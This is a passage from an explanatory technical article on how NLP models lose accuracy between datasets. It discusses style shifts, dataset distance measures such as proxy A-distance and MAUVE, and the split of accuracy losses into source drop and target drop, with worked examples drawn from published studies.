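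The newer results suggest that such changes explain much of the loss. On the free Bible rewrites, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, DeepSeek Chat and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B all scored between 80% and 84%, about the same as GPT-4. If the difficulty lay mainly in understanding biblical English, the stronger models should have done clearly better. GPT-4 classified 98 fewer sentences correctly after the rewrite, and having people relabel the rewrites would show how many still express the original opinion.

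Low scores can also have causes other than style. In the *aiXamine* tests, a small Qwen2.5 model trained on another model's reasoning averaged 14% over the ten versions. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

Unfamiliar style probably accounted for part of GPT-3.5's loss. In another experiment, *DecodingTrust* put eight labelled examples in the prompt, either original SST-2 sentences or sentences in the same style as the test. Matching the style raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 6 to 7 points on the free Shakespeare, Bible and poetry rewrites but made no difference on tweets. GPT-4 gained only about 1 point on the three older styles. Examples cannot restore sentiment that a rewrite has removed, so GPT-3.5 must have been misreading some sentences whose sentiment was still recoverable.

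Current language models would probably preserve the meaning better than the paraphrasing model did. However, they have stylistic tendencies of their own, so a rewritten dataset might differ from the original in more than the intended style.

### The same authors in three genres

Another way to study style is to compare texts that the same people wrote for different purposes. For *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) collected stories, reviews and forum posts from a German fan fiction website. The task was to decide whether two texts had the same author. When they did, the texts came from different stories, reviews of different works or different forum threads, which made it harder to recognise the author by topic.

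In the original data, the best models had F1 scores of 0.89 on reviews, 0.80 on stories and 0.78 on forum posts. But the stories averaged 1,358 words, the reviews 184 and the forum posts 173, and the training sets also differed in size. Kiefer and colleagues therefore built a second version with 500 words per text and 3,640 samples per dataset. The best F1 score was still highest on reviews, at 0.86, compared with 0.74 on both stories and forum posts, so neither length nor the amount of training data explains why reviews are easier.

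The controlled version holds the website, text length and training size fixed and draws on many of the same writers, but it does not hold the topic fixed. Kiefer and colleagues also joined several short texts by the same author to reach 500 words, so a typical 500-word "review" combines almost three reviews, while a 500-word "story" is the beginning of a single chapter.

To find out how much of an author's style carries over between genres, Kiefer and colleagues measured more than 4,000 features of the texts and gave each a stability score:

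stability = 1 − σ_within / (σ_between + ε)

Here σ_within is how much the feature varies between genres for the same author, σ_between is how much it varies between authors, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose authors' average sentence lengths typically differ by 5 words. If one author's average varies by 2 words between genres, the stability is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. If it varies by 6 words, the stability is −0.2, and genre affects sentence length more than authorship does.

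Between reviews and forum posts, 85% of the features had positive scores. Between reviews and stories, only 48% did, and the average score was −0.06. For about half the features, switching from reviews to stories changed the writing more than switching authors would have. So two datasets may differ greatly in style even if the same people wrote both.

Style also changes over time. The best model had an F1 score of 0.90 for reviews written less than a year apart and 0.69 for reviews written nine to ten years apart. This is a reason to check the dates of two datasets from the same website before assuming their styles match.

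These results do not show how much a change of style would affect a sentiment classifier. In authorship verification, style reveals the answer, so it is a semantic feature and topic is a background feature. In sentiment analysis, style is mostly background, so a change that hides an author's identity may still leave their opinion of a film clear.

On the original data, a language model fine-tuned on a mixture of all the genre combinations compared texts from two different genres better than models trained specifically for that combination. On the smaller controlled datasets, every model performed worse across genres, which Kiefer and colleagues attribute mainly to the lack of training data.

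### Passive voice and other measurable features

Style can also be described by features that a program can count. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) measured 80 of them, including verb tenses, pronouns, readability and passive voice. They wanted to know whether these features could explain why detectors of machine-written text often fail on unfamiliar datasets.

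They used abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions, with machine-written counterparts from seven language models. Each counterpart had the same topic as a human text and roughly the same length. They then varied one part of the set-up at a time:

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-prompt | Prompting method | Language model and dataset |
| Cross-model | Language model | Prompting method and dataset |
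| Cross-dataset | Dataset | Language model and prompting method |

For each feature, they first calculated the difference between human and machine-written texts, then how much that difference changed from the training data to the test data:

Δ = (human − machine, in training) − (human − machine, in testing)

For example, if passive verbs make up 4% of the words in human-written abstracts and 2% in machine-written ones, the difference is 2 percentage points. If the figures for news are 2% and 1.5%, the difference is 0.5 points, and Δ is 1.5 points for a detector trained on abstracts and tested on news. Xia and colleagues then calculated the correlation between Δ and the detectors' accuracy.

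Of the 80 features, passive voice had the strongest correlation with accuracy in the cross-dataset test, at 0.30 for detectors based on DeBERTa and 0.29 for those based on RoBERTa. That accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in accuracy. With so many features, some will also appear to matter by chance, and after Xia and colleagues corrected for this, none of the cross-dataset correlations was statistically significant. They conclude that broader differences between the datasets probably explain the variation.

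In the other tests, some features remained significant after the correction. When only the language model changed, the accuracy of the DeBERTa detectors had a correlation of 0.42 with the use of the past tense. The accuracy of the RoBERTa detectors correlated most strongly with the use of the pronoun "it", at 0.39. Detectors trained on the same text can therefore be sensitive to different aspects of style.

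The formula may also miss some effects because Δ can be positive or negative. Moving from abstracts to news gives the opposite Δ from moving from news to abstracts. If accuracy fell equally in both directions, the correlation would be zero even if passive voice caused the whole loss. Using the absolute value of Δ would detect this effect.

The cross-dataset test also doesn't control for topic. Abstracts contain more passive verbs than the other texts, but they are also about science. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from correlations which difference causes a detector to fail, and suggest controlled changes to the texts as a next step. For example, a tester could change "We measured the samples" to the passive "The samples were measured" and check whether the detector's answer changes.

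## Measuring the distance between two datasets

Length, vocabulary, topic and style usually change together from one dataset to another. A developer with labelled reviews from one website and unlabelled reviews from another may therefore want a single number for the overall difference. Jensen-Shannon divergence is one option, but it is based on word counts and does not reflect word order or context. Three common alternatives compare whole texts without using labels: the cosine similarity between average embeddings, the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the datasets apart, and MAUVE, which compares the distributions of their embeddings.

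### Cosine similarity between average embeddings

Yuan and colleagues used average embeddings to compare their seven sentiment datasets. They ran every text through SimCSE, an encoder that gives sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. They then averaged the embeddings in each dataset to get its centroid, μ, and calculated the cosine of the angle between each pair of centroids:

cos(μ_S, μ_T) = (μ_S · μ_T) / (‖μ_S‖ · ‖μ_T‖)

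The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two centroids and adds the products, and ‖μ‖ is the length of a centroid. The cosine is 1 if the centroids point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Yuan and colleagues multiply the cosine by 100.

An average doesn't measure how the texts vary around it. For example, if each embedding has only two numbers, every text in one dataset could be at (1, 1), while in a second dataset, half are at (2, 0) and half at (0, 2). Both centroids are (1, 1), so their similarity is perfect, although the two datasets have no embeddings in common.

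The measure can also miss large differences in length. Of the 21 pairs of sentiment datasets, Yelp and DynaSent have the highest similarity, at 88.99, even though Yelp's texts are about ten times as long. Many of DynaSent's sentences come from Yelp, so the two datasets cover much the same subjects. An embedding has the same number of entries for a 13-word sentence as for a 130-word review, and the average embedding seems to reflect mainly what the texts are about.

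Similar subject matter does not guarantee useful training data. In *Data Selection Strategies for Multi-Domain Sentiment Analysis*, Ruder, Ghaffari and Breslin (2017) used tweets, text messages, and reviews of laptops and restaurants. For each target dataset, they trained a simple word-based classifier on texts from the most similar source. When they measured similarity with averaged word vectors, these classifiers beat those trained on randomly chosen texts for most targets but did worse on average. For sarcastic tweets, laptops and restaurants, this measure selected sources that were similar in meaning but less helpful for predicting sentiment. Jensen-Shannon divergence between word frequencies selected better sources.

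### A classifier that tells the datasets apart

Another approach is to train a classifier to guess which dataset a text comes from. The tester draws equal numbers of texts from each dataset, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the classifier does no better than chance, it has found no difference between the datasets.

The *proxy A-distance* turns the classifier's error rate into a distance. Suppose the classifier says "target" for a share a of the source texts and a share b of the target texts. With equal numbers of each, its error rate is

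ε = ½ · [a + (1 − b)]

Rearranging gives b − a = 1 − 2ε. The A-distance in theory is twice the largest such gap that any classifier of a chosen type can achieve. In practice, testers train one classifier and use its error rate:

proxy A-distance = 2 · (1 − 2ε)

If a classifier misidentifies 200 of 2,000 test texts, its error rate ε is 0.1 and the distance is 2 · (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. Random guessing gives a distance of 0, and a perfect classifier gives 2. Some papers leave out the factor of 2, so their distances run from 0 to 1.

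For comparison, Søgaard and colleagues' classifier for newspaper text was 64% accurate within the Penn Treebank and 69% accurate between the Treebank and Xinhua news. These accuracies would give distances of 0.56 and 0.76 if the classes were balanced.

A simple word-based classifier can separate SST-2 and IMDb perfectly, which puts them at the maximum distance of 2. Yet the cosine similarity between SST and IMDb is 84.62, the third highest of the 21 pairs. The average embeddings are close because both datasets are about films, but the classifier can use any difference, including length, the word "I" or a rating at the end. A single formatting difference, such as HTML line breaks left in the text, can be enough to separate two datasets whose reviews are otherwise alike.

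The measure also cannot distinguish between degrees of difference once the classifier separates the datasets perfectly. IMDb and a collection of tax forms would then both be at distance 2 from SST-2, even though IMDb, like SST-2, contains film reviews.

Results also depend on the classifier. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect whether a language model had been trained on a particular author's work, which requires comparison texts from the same distribution. They tried to produce such texts by having GPT-4 paraphrase the originals. A bag-of-words classifier separated paraphrases from originals with an AUC of 76.2%, while a small Transformer trained from scratch reached 99.0%. The bag-of-words model could use only word frequencies, such as GPT-4's frequent use of "remarkable" and "moreover". A low proxy A-distance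 from a weak classifier is therefore poor evidence that two datasets are alike.

Zhao and colleagues randomly shuffled one blogger's posts before dividing them into sets, but the Transformer could still tell two of the sets apart slightly better than chance, with AUCs between 52.0% and 58.6%. They attribute this to each post's own topic and words. The difference between the sets tended to grow as they took more passages from each post. A baseline from two random parts of one dataset is therefore useful here too, as long as all the text from each document stays in the same part.

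### MAUVE

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) developed MAUVE to compare machine-written text with human text, but it works on any two collections. It keeps more information than a centroid because it records how many texts lie in each region of the embedding space.

The program first computes an embedding for every text, by default with the language model GPT-2 Large. It then pools the embeddings from both datasets and groups them into k clusters of similar texts. Counting the share of each dataset's texts in each cluster gives two lists of probabilities, P and Q. The program compares both lists with a series of mixtures:

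R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q

where λ runs from 0 to 1. Each mixture gives one point on a curve:

x = exp(−c · KL(Q‖R_λ)), y = exp(−c · KL(P‖R_λ))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, computed here with natural logarithms, and c is a scaling constant that Pillutla and colleagues set to 5. MAUVE is the area under the curve, with higher values for greater similarity and a score of 1 for identical lists. At λ = ½, the average of the two divergences is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so MAUVE extends that measure from words to clusters of texts and from one mixture to many.

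For example, the texts in two datasets might form two clusters, one about films and one about books. If 90% of one dataset and 10% of the other are about films, then P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.1, 0.9). Both divergences at λ = ½ are 0.368, so the curve passes through the point where x and y equal exp(−5 · 0.368) = 0.16. MAUVE, the area under the whole curve, is 0.08. If the shares are 60% and 40% instead, MAUVE is 0.98, so with these settings a moderate difference in the mix of topics hardly lowers the score. Datasets with no cluster in common score 0.004.

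MAUVE often agrees with a trained classifier. Pillutla and colleagues ranked several text generators by MAUVE and by how well a classifier could tell their output from human text. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96 for news and 0.89 for stories. MAUVE takes less computation because it requires no training.

Replacing texts with cluster numbers discards every difference within a cluster. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, express this as a sum:

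KL between texts = KL between clusters + KL within clusters

MAUVE compares only how much of each dataset falls in each cluster, so it does not measure differences within a cluster. If critics' and viewers' opinions of comedies fall in the same cluster, MAUVE does not detect the difference in how they write. Pimentel and colleagues also found that removing every "a", "an" and "the" made little difference to cluster-based scores. MAUVE might therefore miss part of the difference between headlines, which often omit these words, and ordinary news sentences.

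GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and MAUVE normally uses GPT-2's representation of the last token. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found that this version of MAUVE is insensitive to errors near the beginning or middle of a text. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the problem by replacing tokens at the start with random ones. If the reviews in one dataset all open with a product name and those in another do not, the MAUVE score may hardly reflect the difference.

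Averaging the representations of all the tokens in a text takes its beginning into account, but it discards the spread and shape of their distribution, just as averaging a dataset's embeddings does. Kornhardt and colleagues instead keep a vector for every token, treat each text as a cloud of points, and compare the two datasets as collections of clouds. Their measure correlated better with human rankings of text generators than MAUVE did.

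MAUVE's settings can change its scores without changing how it ranks text generators. When Pillutla and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 100 to 5,000, the ranking stayed almost the same. Kornhardt and colleagues found that the score itself changes with the number of texts and clusters. With the common choice of one cluster for every ten texts, it was still changing at 5,000 texts. MAUVE scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same encoder, number of texts and number of clusters.

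### Similarity and accuracy for six sentiment datasets

Yuan and colleagues' data allow a small test of whether similarity predicts accuracy. They trained T5-large, a language model from 2019, on their Amazon dataset and tested it on the other six. Its accuracy on the Amazon test set was 90.94%.

| Target dataset | Classes | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | 2 | 86.02 | 95.63 |
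| DynaSent | 3 | 57.30 | 47.38 |
| Yelp | 3 | 49.22 | 89.25 |
| IMDb | 2 | 36.67 | 92.69 |
| SST | 3 | 33.70 | 75.16 |
| SemEval | 3 | 24.74 | 49.90 |

The rank correlation between similarity and accuracy is 0.37, where 1 means that the datasets rank in the same order on both and 0 means no relation. DynaSent is the main exception, with the second-highest similarity and the lowest accuracy. Without it, the correlation is 0.90.

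There is good reason to treat DynaSent separately, because its sentences are meant to mislead a model and can be much harder to classify than an Amazon review about the same things. But with only six datasets, a random ordering would give a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time, and removing the worst-fitting dataset after seeing the results will improve almost any correlation.

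The number of classes also affects the comparison. DSC and IMDb contain no neutral reviews, which are probably the hardest to classify, and the model scored higher on both than on Amazon itself. Among the four targets with three classes, the rank correlation is −0.2, again because of DynaSent.

A classifier can transfer well even between very different datasets. SST and Yelp have a similarity of 19.43, the lowest of all the pairs, yet the SST-2 classifier in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* lost no accuracy on Yelp. That test had only two classes, so it excluded the neutral reviews that might have lowered accuracy.

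### Which divergences track losses in accuracy

Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) made a larger comparison in *Domain Divergences*. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on one dataset at a time, tested it on others, and correlated the drop in its score with 12 measures of divergence. They used roughly 130 pairs of datasets for part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations) and sentiment analysis. The table shows seven of the measures. A higher correlation means that larger distances went with larger drops. For coverage, the correlation should be negative.

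| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Named entities | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi divergence | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.394 | 0.384 | 0.715 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Vocabulary coverage | −0.437 | −0.457 | −0.568 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.378 | 0.463 | 0.448 |
| Cosine | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

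No measure was best for every task. For sentiment, the three best measures all compare word frequencies. These measures are nearly the same, since Rényi divergence generalises Kullback-Leibler divergence and the two almost coincide at the setting Kashyap and colleagues chose. They recommend Jensen-Shannon divergence as a simple baseline, and proxy A-distance when there are enough texts to train a classifier. They call cosine unreliable, but they used it to compare individual texts instead of centroids, so their result does not directly test Yuan and colleagues' method.

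The sentiment correlations are based on only five datasets, or 20 pairs if each direction counts separately. Four of the datasets contain product reviews and the fifth contains film reviews. Some of the largest drops in score occur when a model trained on product reviews is tested on film reviews. For example, a model trained on clothing reviews scored 91 on clothing, between 85 and 91 on the other products, and 77 on films. Film reviews presumably also have the most distinctive vocabulary, so this one dataset may produce much of the correlation. Film reviews are also harder to classify, since even a model trained on them scored only 82.5 on them.

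Jensen-Shannon divergence, proxy A-distance, MAUVE and the cosine between centroids each give the same value in both directions, but how much performance a model loses when it moves between datasets can depend heavily on the direction. In Kashyap and colleagues' tests on named entities, a model trained on CoNLL, a collection of news stories, had an F1 score of 0.90 on CoNLL and 0.37 on tweets. A model trained on the tweets scored 0.50 on tweets and 0.66 on CoNLL. No symmetric distance can predict both the 53-point loss and the 16-point gain.

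*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) tested Jensen-Shannon divergence on seven tasks. It compared the divergence with the *source drop*, a model's score on the source minus its score on the target, and with the *target drop*, how far the model's score on the target falls below that of a model trained on the target. The table gives the rank correlation between the divergence and each drop, averaged over models.

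| Task | Source drop, fine-tuned | Target drop, fine-tuned | Target drop, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Sentiment towards particular aspects | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Natural language inference | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Question answering | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Question generation | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Summarisation | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Writing titles for reviews | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

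For fine-tuned models, divergence correlated with the target drop at least as strongly as with the source drop on every task. This makes sense because the source drop also depends on how hard the target is, which word frequencies do not measure. The correlations were strongest for the two sentiment tasks, where moving to another dataset had a larger effect. On question answering, the fine-tuned models lost only 0.6 points on average, so there was little drop for any distance measure to predict.

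Few-shot models lost less performance than fine-tuned models, and Jensen-Shannon divergence predicted their losses poorly. A few examples in a prompt probably tie a model to the source less strongly than fine-tuning does. The few-shot figures are less certain, because Calderon and colleagues tested these models on only three datasets per task, which gives six directed pairs, compared with 30 for fine-tuned models on sentiment. The few-shot models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, date from 2023. There is little reason to expect a strong relation between the divergence and the loss for a current model with a few reviews in its prompt.

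### Distances between users' prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested MAUVE on real requests to chatbots. They divided English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, by time, user group and location. They then fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts and responses from one part and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a model trained on data matching the test prompts. The loss rate is the share of comparisons the matched model won.

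| Difference between training and test prompts | Average MAUVE | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% |

Random samples from the whole collection had an average MAUVE of 0.96, so all three divisions produced real differences. Both the distance and the loss rate tended to increase as the gap in time grew. But MAUVE did not rank the three kinds of difference by their effect on the loss rate. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high between user groups. Prompts differed far more between locations than between user groups, but changing the location had almost no effect on the loss rate.

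The test design may explain part of this. In the tests over time, the matched model could be trained on data from any period up to the test, including the earlier months that supplied the other model's data. The two models therefore had more similar training data than those in the other tests, which would make large losses less likely. Even so, user groups and locations had similar loss rates at very different distances, so a MAUVE score alone does not indicate how much performance will fall.

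### What a distance can tell before labels exist

A developer can measure the distance between the source and target texts before anyone has labelled the target, and check whether it is larger than the distance between two random parts of the source. A dataset classifier can also help explain the difference. If its most influential features are HTML tags, the developer can remove the tags and run the comparison again. If they are words such as "broth" and "waiter", the datasets differ in topic.

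A distance can also help a developer choose among several labelled sources for fine-tuning a small sentiment model. The evidence for this use is better for Jensen-Shannon divergence than for cosine similarity, though it comes mostly from a few collections of product reviews. It makes sense to compare sources with similar text lengths and labelling methods, and to treat small differences in the ranking as ties. Ruder and colleagues also used a dataset classifier to score individual source texts by how likely they were to belong to the target, which lets a developer select texts from several sources.

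A distance computed only from texts cannot show whether two datasets' labels mean the same thing. All the measures would stay the same if every label in the target dataset were swapped, or if the two datasets used "neutral" differently, as SST and DynaSent do. Kashyap and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming covariate shift, meaning that the texts differ but the relation between text and label does not. A developer cannot check that assumption without labels for the target dataset.

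For the same reason, there is no general threshold above which a distance means a model will fail. Calderon and colleagues conclude that predicting performance on the target dataset requires some labelled data from it. Even a small random sample helps. If a model is right on 170 of 200 labelled reviews, its estimated accuracy is 85%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The sample should be random even if a dataset classifier has identified the least familiar reviews. Labelling those first may help with training, but accuracy on them alone would not represent the whole target dataset.

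## What a drop in accuracy between datasets measures

Suppose a sentiment classifier is right on 95% of SST-2's test sentences but on only 85% of a labelled random sample from another dataset. The model may have failed to transfer what it learned, but the drop could also have other causes. The new texts may be harder, so that even a model trained on them would score only 86%. The new dataset may have different labelling rules, such as counting lukewarm reviews as negative. The proportions of positive and negative labels may also differ. A classifier that recognises praise more reliably than criticism will score lower on a dataset with more criticism, even if its accuracy on each is unchanged.

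### Source drop and target drop

Calderon and colleagues separate difficulty from the other explanations with three scores. SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source dataset, ST is the same model's score on the target, and TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target. From these they define

source drop = SS − ST
target drop = TT − ST
in-domain difference = SS − TT

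Adding and subtracting TT in the first line shows how the three are related:

SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT)
source drop = target drop + in-domain difference

In the example above, the source drop is 95 − 85 = 10 points. If a model trained on the new dataset would score 86% on it, the target drop is 86 − 85 = 1 point and the in-domain difference is 95 − 86 = 9 points. Most of the loss then comes from moving to a harder dataset, and training on it would recover only one point.

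Most papers report only the source drop, because measuring the target drop requires enough labelled target data to train a second model. The target drop is easier to measure with few-shot prompting, since the tester only has to replace the source examples in the prompt with a few target examples.

Either drop can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. Calderon and colleagues name them and illustrate them with invented scores:

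| Name | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| Observed | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 |
| Unobserved | 70 | 90 | 80 | −10 | 10 |
| No Challenge | 80 | 90 | 95 | −15 | −5 |

In the Classic case, the model does worse on the target dataset than on the source, and worse than a model trained on the target. In the Unobserved case, the score rises by 10 points when the model is tested on an easier target dataset, so a developer may see no problem, but training on the target would add another 10 points.

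A negative target drop means that a model trained on another dataset does better on the target than a model trained on the target itself. Calderon and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen with mathematics problems. In the No Challenge case, a model trained on graduate problems may do better on elementary problems than a model trained on elementary ones. In the Observed case, a model trained on elementary problems may solve the warm-up questions in a graduate set, while a model trained on the graduate set may fail to learn even the basics because the problems are too hard. Negative target drops can also come from chance, or from too few training examples in the target dataset.

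### SST-2 and IMDb

Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on SST-2 and on IMDb and tested each model on both datasets, so the two drops can be calculated from their results. The table compares RoBERTa with an older convolutional network that uses fixed word vectors. Each drop is the difference between two rounded accuracies.

| Model | Source → target | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | Target drop |
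|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | SST-2 → IMDb | 95.6 | 94.3 | 92.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| RoBERTa | IMDb → SST-2 | 94.3 | 95.6 | 91.0 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Convolutional | SST-2 → IMDb | 84.8 | 91.0 | 81.0 | 3.8 | 10.0 |
| Convolutional | IMDb → SST-2 | 91.0 | 84.8 | 80.0 | 11.0 | 4.8 |

RoBERTa's source drops are almost the same in both directions, but its target drop is three times as large from IMDb to SST-2 as from SST-2 to IMDb. So training on full-length reviews was a poorer substitute for training on critics' sentences than the reverse.

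For the convolutional network, the source drop from IMDb to SST-2 is almost three times the source drop from SST-2 to IMDb, but the target drop from IMDb to SST-2 is half the target drop in the other direction. When trained and tested on the same dataset, this model scores 6.2 points lower on SST-2 than on IMDb. The source drop includes that difference, which makes the loss look larger from IMDb to SST-2 and smaller from SST-2 to IMDb.

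In-domain scores also depend on how the builders split their data. According to IMDb's README file, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, the training and test reviews are about different films, and no film has more than 30 reviews. A model trained and tested on IMDb is therefore tested on unfamiliar titles, actors and plots. If the same films appeared in both parts, TT would probably be higher, and so would the target drop from SST-2.

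### CNN and the *Daily Mail*

Difficulty explains much more of the drop in another of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. They divided ReCoRD, a reading comprehension dataset, into questions about CNN articles and questions about *Daily Mail* articles. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the right one. All the models in this table moved from CNN to the *Daily Mail*:

| Model | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | In-domain difference | Target drop |
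|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocQA | 39.0 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 1.1 |
| DistilBERT | 45.0 | 36.7 | 34.8 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| BERT-base | 53.2 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| BERT-large | 67.2 | 61.2 | 59.8 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| RoBERTa | 71.5 | 73.0 | 72.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 | 0.8 |

DocQA, an older question-answering model, scores 9.3 points lower on the *Daily Mail* than on CNN when trained on CNN. Training it on *Daily Mail* articles instead would have raised its *Daily Mail* score by only 1.1 points. When DocQA is trained on the *Daily Mail*, its score rises from 30.8 there to 36.9 on CNN. This is still 2.1 points below the 39.0 it scores on CNN when trained on CNN, so it is an Unobserved case with a target drop of 2.1 points.

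Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that scores depended mainly on the test set and suggested that the *Daily Mail* questions were harder. However, they were not harder for RoBERTa, which scored slightly higher on the *Daily Mail* than on CNN. Difficulty therefore depends on both the dataset and the model. RoBERTa would seem 10 points more robust than DocQA if we compared only their source drops, but the improvement in target drop is 0.3 points. RoBERTa mostly got better at answering the *Daily Mail* questions, wherever its training articles came from.

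### A study of 14,000 shifts

Calderon and colleagues calculated both drops for 21 models on seven tasks, in more than 14,000 combinations of model, set-up, source and target. Each task has five or six domains, mostly different topics within one dataset, such as reviews of books and of beauty products. They gave every domain in a task the same number of training examples, kept the label proportions the same, and used every domain as both source and target.

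With that design, the average source drop equals the average target drop, because each in-domain score is added as often as it is subtracted and the in-domain differences cancel out. The table gives this average in points, then the share of the variation in fine-tuned models' drops that the in-domain difference accounts for (R²).

| Task | Average drop, fine-tuned | Average drop, few-shot | Source drop explained | Target drop explained |
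|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 3.45 | 1.29 | 34% | 8% |
| Sentiment towards particular aspects | 22.99 | 3.37 | 27% | 12% |
| Natural language inference | 2.72 | 2.20 | 83% | 6% |
| Question answering | 0.60 | 0.49 | 75% | 14% |
| Question generation | 0.17 | 0.13 | 96% | 2% |
| Summarisation | 0.93 | 0.45 | 95% | 58% |
| Writing titles for reviews | 1.24 | 0.18 | 92% | 60% |

The few-shot models, which date from 2023, had smaller average drops on every task. On the three sentiment domains used to test both types of model, the average score fell from 95.5 to 91.7 for the best fine-tuned model and from 95.2 to 94.7 for GPT-4.

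Individual losses can be much larger than the average. RoBERTa-large lost an average of 3 points on sentiment, but its worst source drop was 13.9 points and its worst target drop was 19.8. For fine-tuned models, the Classic case was the most common and made up more than half of the shifts on most tasks. If changing domains had no effect, the Classic case would make up a third of shifts, because ST is the lowest of the three scores in two of their six possible orders. For few-shot models, all four cases were common.

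On five of the seven tasks, the in-domain difference accounts for at least three quarters of the variation in source drops. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a large source drop is often a sign of a harder target. Their conclusion is sound, but part of the correlation follows from the definitions, because the source drop includes the in-domain difference. If every target drop were exactly 20 points, the in-domain difference would explain all the variation in source drops, and every model would still have a serious problem. They acknowledge that a high R² is compatible with large target drops.

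### Challenge sets and hard targets

A challenge set is a collection of test examples made or selected to be difficult for models. Calderon and colleagues argue that such sets make models look more fragile than they are. In their invented example, three domains have in-domain scores of 90, 80 and 70. The average source drop is 2.5 points over all six moves between domains. Over the three moves to a harder domain, it is 15 points, although the average target drop is only 1.7. Testing only on difficult targets is like looking only at those three moves.

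Their experiments used natural changes of topic and no challenge sets, so the conclusion about challenge sets is an extrapolation. It applies to the source drop, but some challenge sets may also produce large target drops. For DynaSent, for example, Potts and colleagues began with a RoBERTa model trained on five sets of reviews and chose the first round's test sentences so that this model would do no better than chance. Its average F1 score was 33.3. A second model, which also trained on sentences from that round, scored 81.4, close to the human score, which they conservatively estimated at 88.0. The test was therefore hard for the first model but quite learnable, and the 48-point gap between the two models is mostly a target drop. The gap still overstates how badly the first model would do on ordinary sentences from Yelp, because the builders chose the test sentences to be hard for that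 particular model.

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks were so easy that they could not measure progress and led researchers to overestimate robustness. If three models score 97%, 97.5% and 98% on 1,000 test examples, the differences are within the margin of error, and a better model could score only slightly higher. They therefore gave priority to the target datasets on which a model trained on the source dataset lost the most accuracy.

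Harder tests can also change which model comes first. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) altered the texts in existing tests for embedding models, for example by changing their length or language. On the English datasets, scores fell by an average of 8.4 points. NV-Embed-v2 fell from first place to fourth, and F2LLM-v2-4B rose from second to first. The largest drops came from changing the language, and the paper warns against treating them as a weakness in models that people will use only in English. The new ranking is therefore more useful to people who expect such changes in their own texts.

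If benchmark builders choose target datasets by how much a source-trained model's accuracy drops on them, they favour datasets with difficult texts or different labelling rules as well as those on which transfer fails. They can keep the hard targets and also publish the score of a model trained on each one, so that readers can see how much of the drop better transfer might recover.

### Different proportions of labels

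A model's accuracy is the average of its accuracies on each class, weighted by how common each class is in the dataset. A classifier that is right on 98% of positive reviews and 82% of negative ones scores 90% on a balanced dataset, 96.4% if nine in ten reviews are positive, and 83.6% if nine in ten are negative. Reporting accuracy separately for each class, or averaging the classes with equal weight, removes the effect of class balance.

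Proportions can also change what a model learns. In their main question-answering test, Calderon and colleagues set the share of unanswerable questions at 20% in every domain. When they let the share vary between 5% and 40%, as it did in the original data, RoBERTa-large's average drop rose only from 0.3 to 0.5 points, but its worst source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7 points and its worst target drop from 2.5 to 10.6.

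Calderon and colleagues attribute the larger drops to difficulty, since domains with more unanswerable questions tend to have lower scores. Difficulty explains the source drop but does not fully explain the target drop, because the target drop compares two models on the same questions. A model trained on few unanswerable questions probably also learned to answer when it should not.

### Different labelling rules

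The target drop does not separate errors in interpreting the target's texts from differences in labelling rules, because a model trained on the target learns both its language and its rules. If one dataset labels "The food was okay" as neutral and another labels it as positive, a model trained on the first can interpret the sentence correctly and still be marked wrong on the second.

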